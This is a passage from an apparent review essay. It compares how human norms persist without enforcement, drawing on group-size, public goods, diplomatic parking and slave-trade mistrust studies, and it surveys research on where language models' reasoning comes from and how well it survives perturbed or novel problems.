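In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. They calculated that if members of large groups had been as capable as members of small ones, even fewer large groups would have lost the net. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) objected that this calculation treats players as independent when they were learning from one another. He and his colleagues estimated that a player working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up with only arrowheads. The chance that every member would end up with only arrowheads would then be 64 per cent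 for a pair ($0.8^2$) and less than 3 per cent for a group of sixteen ($0.8^{16}$). The results were close to these predictions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. These data contain no clear evidence that being in a large group made anyone better at making nets, but it did make it much more likely that at least one person could still make them. That may be enough to keep a skill alive, provided the others can find that person when they need to.

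In a later experiment, having more people to learn from did not help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 people make paper planes in chains of eight "generations". Each person saw planes made by one, two or four people from the generation before. By the eighth generation, flights were 1.2 metres longer among people who saw one plane but had hardly changed among those who saw two or four, even though the larger sets had contained better planes to begin with. Fay and colleagues suspect that participants' memory was overloaded because they had to look at every plane, good or bad, whereas players in Derex's game could go straight to the top scorer.

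### Does population size matter outside the laboratory?

Vaesen and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that real people don't seek out the best practitioner. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from their parents, or always copy whatever is most common, population size makes no difference to skill. Henrich and colleagues answer that learning usually has two stages. Aka children in central Africa, for example, learn most skills from a parent, but young men go on to learn from great elephant hunters. The threshold in the formula stays the same however rarely people copy the best, so even occasional learning from experts is enough for population size to matter.

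Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that tested whether larger populations have more complex tools while controlling for at least one other factor, such as environmental risk. Only two found that they do. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies reuse the same data and that one contains no test. They also think those studies counted the wrong people. The theory concerns everyone who shares know-how, but one dataset treats nine Shoshone communities that intermarried and held rituals together as separate populations. The population estimates are also unreliable. For the Mono Lake Paiute, one source gives 170 people and another gives 7,032.

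These are fair criticisms of the negative results, but they also make the theory harder to test, since almost any disappointing result could mean that the researchers drew the boundary in the wrong place. The theory has better support among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, across 40 such groups. Mark Collard is also one of Vaesen's co-authors. In a later review, *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments in favour of an effect of group size and call the field evidence mixed.

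It isn't obvious that any of this applies to norms. In Henrich's model, learners can tell whose arrows are best, and better arrows pay off at once. Derex and Mesoudi point out that there is no reason to expect larger populations to have more complex folk tales, because a more complex tale isn't necessarily more useful. Most moral norms are more like folk tales than arrows in this respect. Reasoning norms may vary in how hard they are to copy. "Say so if you don't know" can be passed on in a sentence, so $\alpha$ should be small. The habit of checking one's work may be harder to copy, because other people mostly see the finished work. If Henrich is right, a small or isolated group would lose the habit of checking sooner. But this is a guess, because the experiments so far have used nets, knots and paper planes.

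### Cooperation with and without punishment

The standard demonstration that norms decay without support is a game in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed. But each player could earn even more by keeping their own tokens and still receiving a share from what the others contributed.

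The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which, after seeing what the others had given, they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, contributions fell to about 2 of the 20 tokens by the last round without punishment, compared with about 12 with punishment. The gap was wider when the groups stayed together. More than four-fifths of the players gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while more than half of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it.

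Some groups had the punishment rounds first. Their contributions dropped as soon as punishment ended, so ten rounds of cooperation had not built a habit strong enough to last without it. The experimenter could see every decision throughout, so that kind of observation wasn't enough to keep contributions up either.

Many of the players seem to have kept to one norm all along: do your share if the others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked participants how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others did. Nearly a third would give nothing, however much the others gave. In a group that includes both types, contributions will fall over time because those who match the others keep adjusting downwards.

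An older experiment supports this. In James Andreoni's *Why free ride?* (1988), contributions fell over ten rounds. Andreoni then unexpectedly announced that the game would start again, and contributions jumped back up in groups that had stayed together. We would expect this rebound if people still held the norm but had lacked a reason to apply it, and it would be strange if they had unlearned it.

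Later experiments confirm that punishment raises contributions, but how much it benefits the group depends on how long the game lasts and where it is played. Punishing costs both parties money, and over ten rounds the cost can cancel much of the benefit. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Players seldom needed to punish anyone because the threat was enough, and groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. But when Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the ten-round game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), players in some cities, such as Athens and Muscat, often punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves. Punishment did much less to raise cooperation in those cities. So enforcement depends on norms about who deserves to be punished,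 and these norms differ from place to place.

The largest test so far is *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), in which Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and colleagues ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but depending on the rules, it increased earnings by as much as 43 per cent or reduced them by as much as 44 per cent.

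### Diplomats' parking tickets

Strangers playing for tokens have little to guide them except what the other players do. People bring much older norms to everyday situations, and for some years New York City accidentally tested how well these last without enforcement. Diplomats at the United Nations had immunity, so the city could ticket their illegally parked cars but couldn't make them pay. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in the five years to November 2002, with fines totaling more than $18 million.

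Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 unpaid parking tickets each a year, and Egypt's about 140, while those from Norway, Sweden, Japan and Canada had none. In general, the more corrupt a country was according to surveys, the more tickets its diplomats left unpaid. The pattern was strong, though there were exceptions such as Colombia and Turkey, whose diplomats had no unpaid tickets. All the diplomats faced the same shortage of parking spaces and the same lack of consequences, so Fisman and Miguel conclude that they were following norms they had brought from home.

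This is good evidence that a norm can survive without local enforcement, although some support from home may have remained. A Swedish diplomat with 200 unpaid tickets might have had to explain them to a superior in Stockholm or to a newspaper. Diplomats are also a select group, and paying for parking is fairly cheap. They might have found the norm harder to keep if it had cost them a month's salary.

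In late 2002 the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. The diplomats' upbringing had not changed, so enforcement could quickly produce most of the compliance that norms had failed to produce in the worst offenders. It made no difference to Norway's diplomats, who already had no violations. An observer who arrived in 2003 would have seen nearly all the diplomats behaving well, but could not have told who would continue to do so if the city lost its power.

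### Mistrust after the slave trade

A norm that lasts need not be a good one. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon used a survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries, which asked how much they trusted their relatives, their neighbours, other members of their ethnic group and their local council. They compared the answers with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. More than a century after the trade ended, people whose ancestors belonged to groups that had lost more members trusted others less.

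The slave trade could plausibly have caused this mistrust. Many of those enslaved were kidnapped or tricked, sometimes by neighbours or even relatives, so parents had good reason to teach their children to be wary. But traders might instead have bought more slaves from groups that already distrusted one another. To separate the two explanations, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast, which affected how many people traders took but could not itself have been affected by distrust. Distance predicted mistrust in Africa but not in parts of Asia, where there had been no such trade.

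They also looked at people who no longer lived where their ancestors had. If the slave trade reduced trust only by leaving behind bad courts and weak local government, a person's trust should depend on the history of the place where they live now. If families pass on mistrust, it should depend on the history of the person's ethnic group. Both histories mattered, but the group's mattered at least twice as much. The migrants apparently took the norm with them, as the diplomats did.

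Koen Deconinck and Marijke Verpoorten reproduced the results in 2013 and found broadly the same pattern in a later round of the survey. A more general doubt about this type of research remains, because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a survey of thousands of people may contain far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it seems to. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies that trace present-day differences to the distant past. When Kelly replaced the historical variable with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, they often fitted the modern data better. Nunn and Wantchekon's finding is probably more reliable than most because they have evidence beyond a geographic correlation, especially their comparison of migrants, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

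### Why some norms need more upkeep than others

Mistrust may last partly because it keeps people from seeing evidence against it. Someone who never lends a neighbour money never finds out that the neighbour would have paid it back. By contrast, anyone who contributes to a common project soon finds out who didn't. Mistrust can therefore survive for generations without enforcement, while cooperation among strangers may collapse within ten rounds of an experiment. A norm's durability is a poor guide to its value, and if anything these two cases suggest that a wary norm is easier to sustain than a generous one.

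Whether a norm lasts without support also depends on how much people lose by following it, and whether that loss depends on what others do. A Norwegian diplomat who paid for parking was no worse off if the Egyptians didn't pay, but a player who gives 20 tokens while the others give none is subsidising them. By this reasoning, a person can keep checking their own sums alone and with little effort. Admitting mistakes is harder to keep up where rivals never admit theirs, because the honest person then looks like the only one who makes any.

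How people acquired these norms doesn't seem to explain why some needed constant enforcement and others hardly any. The diplomats, the students in Zurich and the people in the African survey had presumably all learned their norms from others. Worse conduct without supervision is therefore not a special weakness of learning from text. Half the students in Zurich gave nothing when nobody could punish them, even though they had grown up with parents, teachers and friends.

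## Training experiments: where models' reasoning comes from and how far it generalises

Researchers can train a language model twice on texts that differ in one respect, whereas they can't raise the students in Zurich again with different parents and teachers. They can also leave a certain kind of problem out of a model's training and then give it one to solve. Such experiments can test what a model learns from people's writing and how far that learning extends beyond the cases in its training.

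### Procedures and facts

A model that solves an arithmetic problem might just be piecing together answers from its pretraining text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which documents had made a model's answers more likely. Measuring this exactly would mean deleting each document, retraining the model and comparing the results, which is impractical for millions of documents. They instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the trained model's weights. They applied this method to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents and two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

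Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that needed simple reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample of documents, in documents with little influence, so the low figures aren't simply due to missing answers.

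The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the task. One was JavaScript code that computes a slope from any two points. For every slope question, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics that gave the method. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on slope questions with different numbers. By contrast, each fact depended mostly on its own set of documents.

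This counts against the idea that models only store answers, at least for tasks like these. But influence mostly did not carry over from one kind of reasoning to another, so the models seem to have learned separate methods for slopes and sums rather than a general ability to calculate. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which researchers chose the pretraining data. Training on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improved particular reasoning abilities, and which abilities improved depended on the algorithm.

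Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. They think this unlikely, because a model should hardly need rare documents to multiply small numbers, and because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not produce the same pattern. This is a good reply for easy tasks, but the researchers chose tasks on which the models were at least 80 per cent correct, so their results don't show what a model relies on when it has no reliable method.

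### Habits of checking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to reasoning norms than a skill like finding slopes is. They looked for four habits in what models write: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

They used the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and received the same reinforcement learning, after which Qwen scored about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Qwen had shown all four habits more often before this training, and it improved as it checked and backtracked more often. Llama hardly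 showed the habits at any stage.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or outperformed Qwen. When the solutions instead had an empty chain of thought, or one padded to the same length with filler, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone didn't help.

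The habits shown in the example solutions mattered more than whether the solutions were right. A version of Llama that had learned only from wrong solutions, written with the same habits, ended up performing as well as one that had learned from correct solutions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. The examples got Llama to check and backtrack, and the automatic scoring then identified which answers were correct.

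When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Late in its training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one candidate after another until it found the answer. When a norm spreads because it earns reward, the parts that don't earn reward can disappear, including the remarks that let a reader follow the check.

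These habits are rare even in mathematical text. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger model search 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, and it found little checking or backtracking, as one would expect if people publish solutions and leave out failed attempts. They then selected documents that contained the habits, had the larger model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. Reinforcement learning then took Llama to about Qwen's level. Documents without the habits, rewritten by the same model, produced little improvement, so the rewriting can't explain the gain.

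This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning norm passes from human text into a model and that how much of it the text contains matters. But the evidence comes from two small models and one game, and Gandhi and colleagues say other tasks may depend on other habits. The habits were also easy to remove. Even Qwen stopped trying them after fine-tuning on empty chains of thought.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

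If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does occasionally, it may add no ability of its own. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and gave each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ each time,

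$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to the model's score at $k = 1$. With $k = 256$ attempts, the model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once.

The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the untrained ones overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 fell.

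Lucky guesses don't explain this pattern. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at 25 school problems that the untrained model rarely solved, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. On two competition problems, the untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the untrained model limits what the trained model can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning raised scores at every $k$, so by their account models could learn new methods from a stronger model but not by practising alone.

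Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but argue that the model can still be learning to solve some new problems. In a typical set-up for RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks), the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight, and pass@256 for that problem is already too close to 1 for more practice to raise it. The practice still concentrates the model on the solutions it produces most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems too unlikely to appear even in 256 attempts.

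Chen and colleagues found both effects in a model with 7 billion weights. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, its first-attempt score on two harder sets rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the untrained model had solved. Part of this could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers' second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the untrained model's level on difficult tests.

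Learning from such problems is hard for a simple reason, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ across the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely. When every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest.

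Cai and colleagues addressed this by adding teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' claim that new methods come from teachers, but it also shows that a small amount of teaching may be enough if reinforcement learning follows.

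Two other studies suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after pretraining improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned worked solutions to the same questions, it mostly improved pass@1. Thirty-two attempts is not many, though. In Yue and colleagues' study, the model without reinforcement learning sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that models are most at risk of losing the ability to solve problems they solve only occasionally, and recommends keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour on those problems. A model can lose a rare method much as a small population loses a craft, because if only one attempt in 500 uses the method, a group of eight attempts will nearly always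 miss it.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptical side with different evidence. It reports that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model favoured but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly increases the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, and that some rare solutions disappear. Chen and colleagues have reasonable evidence that it also adds a few new ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. None of the models in the Yue, Chen or Cai studies had more than 32 billion weights.

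The distinction between adding ability and bringing it out also blurs in long problems. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete about one proof in a thousand. If practice raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete about 60 per cent of them. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it now usually completes a proof that it almost never completed before.

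### Two operations on strings of letters

Outsiders can rarely be sure that a problem is new to a released model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where they controlled every example. Its "words" are strings of letters, and its main tasks combine two operations, rotation and shifting. Rotation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCYR into CCYRN. A model told to rotate and then shift APPLE should write NCCYR as its chain of thought and CCYRN as its answer.

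Two operations can make four two-step combinations. The models got every string exactly right on combinations they had seen in training. When they were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01 per cent of strings right.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
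| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

Rotating each letter 13 places through the alphabet twice brings it back to where it started, so APPLE should remain APPLE. The models did the first rotation correctly but got the second step wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models were copying the most similar combination in their training, a rotation followed by a shift.

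The last row is stranger because the models got the right answer after writing the wrong intermediate step. Shifting and then rotating gives the same answer as rotating and then shifting, but the step in between should be PPLEA instead of NCCYR. The models wrote the step for the order they had learned, so their chain of thought looked like a derivation but didn't follow the instructions.

Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters, and performance also collapsed when a task had more or fewer steps than in training. Model size, which ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, made little difference. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two released models on the same tasks. On the new combination, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52 per cent right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 per cent. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning becomes "a brittle mirage"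 outside the training distribution.

The failure is real, but two operations are too few to support so broad a conclusion. In the training data for the first row of the table, whenever a rotation comes first, the second operation is a shift. A model could therefore learn "after rotating, shift" as easily as "read the next instruction and carry it out", because both rules fit every example. It failed because it learned the wrong rule. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversing the string, but each model still learned only two operations, so the same ambiguity remained. Accuracy on the new combination was between 6 and 10 per cent.

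Models could not have passed some of the other tests by reasoning. When the researchers kept certain letters out of training, accuracy on strings containing them fell to zero. A model trained from scratch had no information about where those letters come in the alphabet, which is an example of what Chomsky called the poverty of the stimulus. Similarly, an English reader could not shift a letter along an alphabet they had never seen.

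The models also recovered easily. Performance on a new combination rose quickly once that combination made up about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. So few examples can't have supplied the answers for all the other strings. The models already had most of what they needed, and the examples apparently corrected how they combined it. Similarly, the unschooled adults reasoned well from strange premises once they had to imagine a distant planet, although they needed only a sentence, not further training.

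### An upper bound on error

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem, which limits how badly a model can do on a test that differs from its training:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the average error on test cases, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on a case. The inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The last term accounts for the chance that the training examples were unrepresentative. The important quantity is $\Delta$, the distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

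The upper bound on error rises with $\Delta$, but the error itself doesn't have to. A simple program that carried out the two operations as instructed would satisfy the same inequality at any $\Delta$ and never make a mistake.

The theorem also stops saying anything once $\Delta$ reaches one half. At that point $2B\Delta$ equals $B$, and the error can't exceed $B$ anyway. When the test consists entirely of a combination that was missing from training, the two distributions share no cases and $\Delta$ is 1. So the theorem is silent about the experiment's most striking result. (The last term has a separate problem. It is valid for a model chosen before anyone looked at the training examples, but training chose the weights to fit them.)

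In another of the paper's theorems, the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. The proof takes as a premise that each new element multiplies that chance by a factor below one, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The case that models' reasoning is a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

### Familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations

A problem can be entirely new even if each step towards solving it is familiar. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to multiply single digits, to multiply by ten and to add, but has never seen 7 × 26. It can work out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182. The distance $\Delta$ between its training problems and this test is 1, even though every step is of a kind it knows.

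The danger is that a mistake changes the questions that follow. If the model writes 7 × 2 = 15, it will go on to add 150 and 42, and even perfect addition will give 192. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the model's expected error into two parts:

$$R \le \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))\big]$$

Here $f$ gives the model's answers and $g$ the correct ones, $\ell$ measures how far apart two answers are, $Q_f$ is the last question the model reaches by its own steps, and $Q_g$ is the last question it would have reached without mistakes. The first term measures the error caused by reaching the wrong final question. The second is small if the final question is familiar. Depending on how sensitive each step is to earlier mistakes, the first term can stay limited, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. So a chain of thought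 can extend what a model learned well beyond its training examples, but it can also turn a small mistake into a large error.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) tested this with a richer version of the letter game. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters in pairs, doubling each letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations. They trained it on chains of three operations, then tested it on longer ones.

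| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, steps written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains, steps written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model could also handle new combinations of operations. When one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a longer chain, accuracy on nine-step problems was 67 to 87 per cent, depending on the operation. When the model no longer kept track by writing out the remaining operations and the current string at each step, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from about 85 to 68 per cent.

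These results are far above 0.01 per cent. Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model that could presumably already reverse a string, so their results don't establish what a model could learn from the exercises alone. But pretraining doesn't explain the whole difference, because Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was also pretrained and was larger, yet still failed. The variety of the training examples is a more likely explanation. They combined five operations in many different orders, so a rule such as "after rotating, shift" would soon give wrong answers, and the model had to read each instruction. It seems to have learned something more like a general skill than a fixed pattern.

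The model got 99.3 per cent of three-step chains right but only 79 per cent of nine-step chains. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per step, it would have got about 98 per cent of the nine-step chains right, so later steps must be harder than earlier ones. Doubling makes the strings longer, which may be one reason, but a longer chain is also less like anything the model practised on.

Liang and colleagues prove a bound too. The error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its separate steps:

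$$R \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

$R_i$ is the average error on step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens the model writes at each step, and $B$ is again the largest possible error. This bound is more useful than one based on $\Delta$, because it can be small for a completely new problem as long as the steps are familiar. But it is also only an upper limit, and it is uninformative once the step errors add up to more than about $0.69/k$, which is less than 0.04 for steps of 20 tokens.

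The study's evidence about mathematics is weaker than its evidence about strings. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two other models on 30,000 problems from the MetaMathQA collection and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 64.4 to 79.2 per cent. It still scored about 79 per cent when the researchers chose training problems that differed from the test in topic, number of steps or size of answer. However, they describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as belonging to the same family, so this is transfer between similar kinds of school problem. The experiment didn't test whether the models could apply school arithmetic at a market stall or to a new kind of mathematics.

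How the models learned may matter more for fragility than how far their reasoning generalised. Deleting a step or changing a number in half of the worked solutions used for training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 79.2 to 75.7 per cent. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions could teach good habits, and with Heyes's view that cultural learning can tolerate imperfect copies. Leaving out the working did far more harm. The model scored 64.4 per cent before any of this training, but only 19.4 per cent after fine-tuning on problems with answers alone.

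## Perturbation tests: does the reasoning of released models survive changed problems?

Outsiders can test a released model's reasoning without knowing its training data. They take problems it already solves, change them in ways that shouldn't matter, and see whether its score falls. In 2024, these perturbation tests made models look very brittle. By 2026, the strongest models did well when only the wording or format changed, but they still did badly when the change introduced something false or impossible.

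### Kiwis and towers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores tended to fall, especially when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. In Shalizi's terms, this looks like too much smoothing, because a remark about five smaller kiwis resembles the usual cue for subtraction.

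*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made puzzles longer instead of rewording them. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five discs take 31 moves and fifteen take 32,767. Models that write long chains of thought solved the small towers, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero.

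Alex Lawsen replied that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within their output limits. The models he tried could, however, write a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers marked models wrong for not solving those cases.

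These objections explain part of the collapse but not all of it. One model solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. If so, it failed to transfer what it had learned to a less familiar puzzle, and the length of the solution was not the cause.

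Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, went back to the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* and made 4,473 altered versions of them, at up to five levels of severity. Most of the alterations kept the numbers and the answer the same. Golsefid's main measure gives more weight to larger changes:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

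Here $c_i$ is 1 if the model answers version $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is the fraction of the text that changed. If a model answers correctly only when the rewording is slight, its stability will therefore be lower than its plain accuracy.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
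| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 21 points but barely changed the scores of the two stronger models. The test was probably easier than Mirzadeh's, because Golsefid checked that the added sentences were irrelevant, while Mirzadeh's clauses were meant to seem relevant. But none of these four models was among the best available in 2026, so the leading ones may well do better.

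### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder problems and much more drastic changes. They rewrote each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school pupils, in 13 reversible ways. One rewriting spells every word backwards, so that "Let p be the least prime number" becomes "teL p eb eht tsael emirp rebmun". Another interleaves two problems letter by letter. For nearly all the rewritings, they explained the rule in plain English in the prompt and told the model to undo it before solving the problem.

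GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. The scores of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell by up to 54 per cent. Layout alone could make a large difference. One rewriting runs the text along the first row of a grid and back along the second, and another runs it down the first column and up the next. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 per cent with rows and 65 per cent with columns, while the open-weight model Qwen3-30B scored 16 per cent with rows and about 1 per cent with columns.

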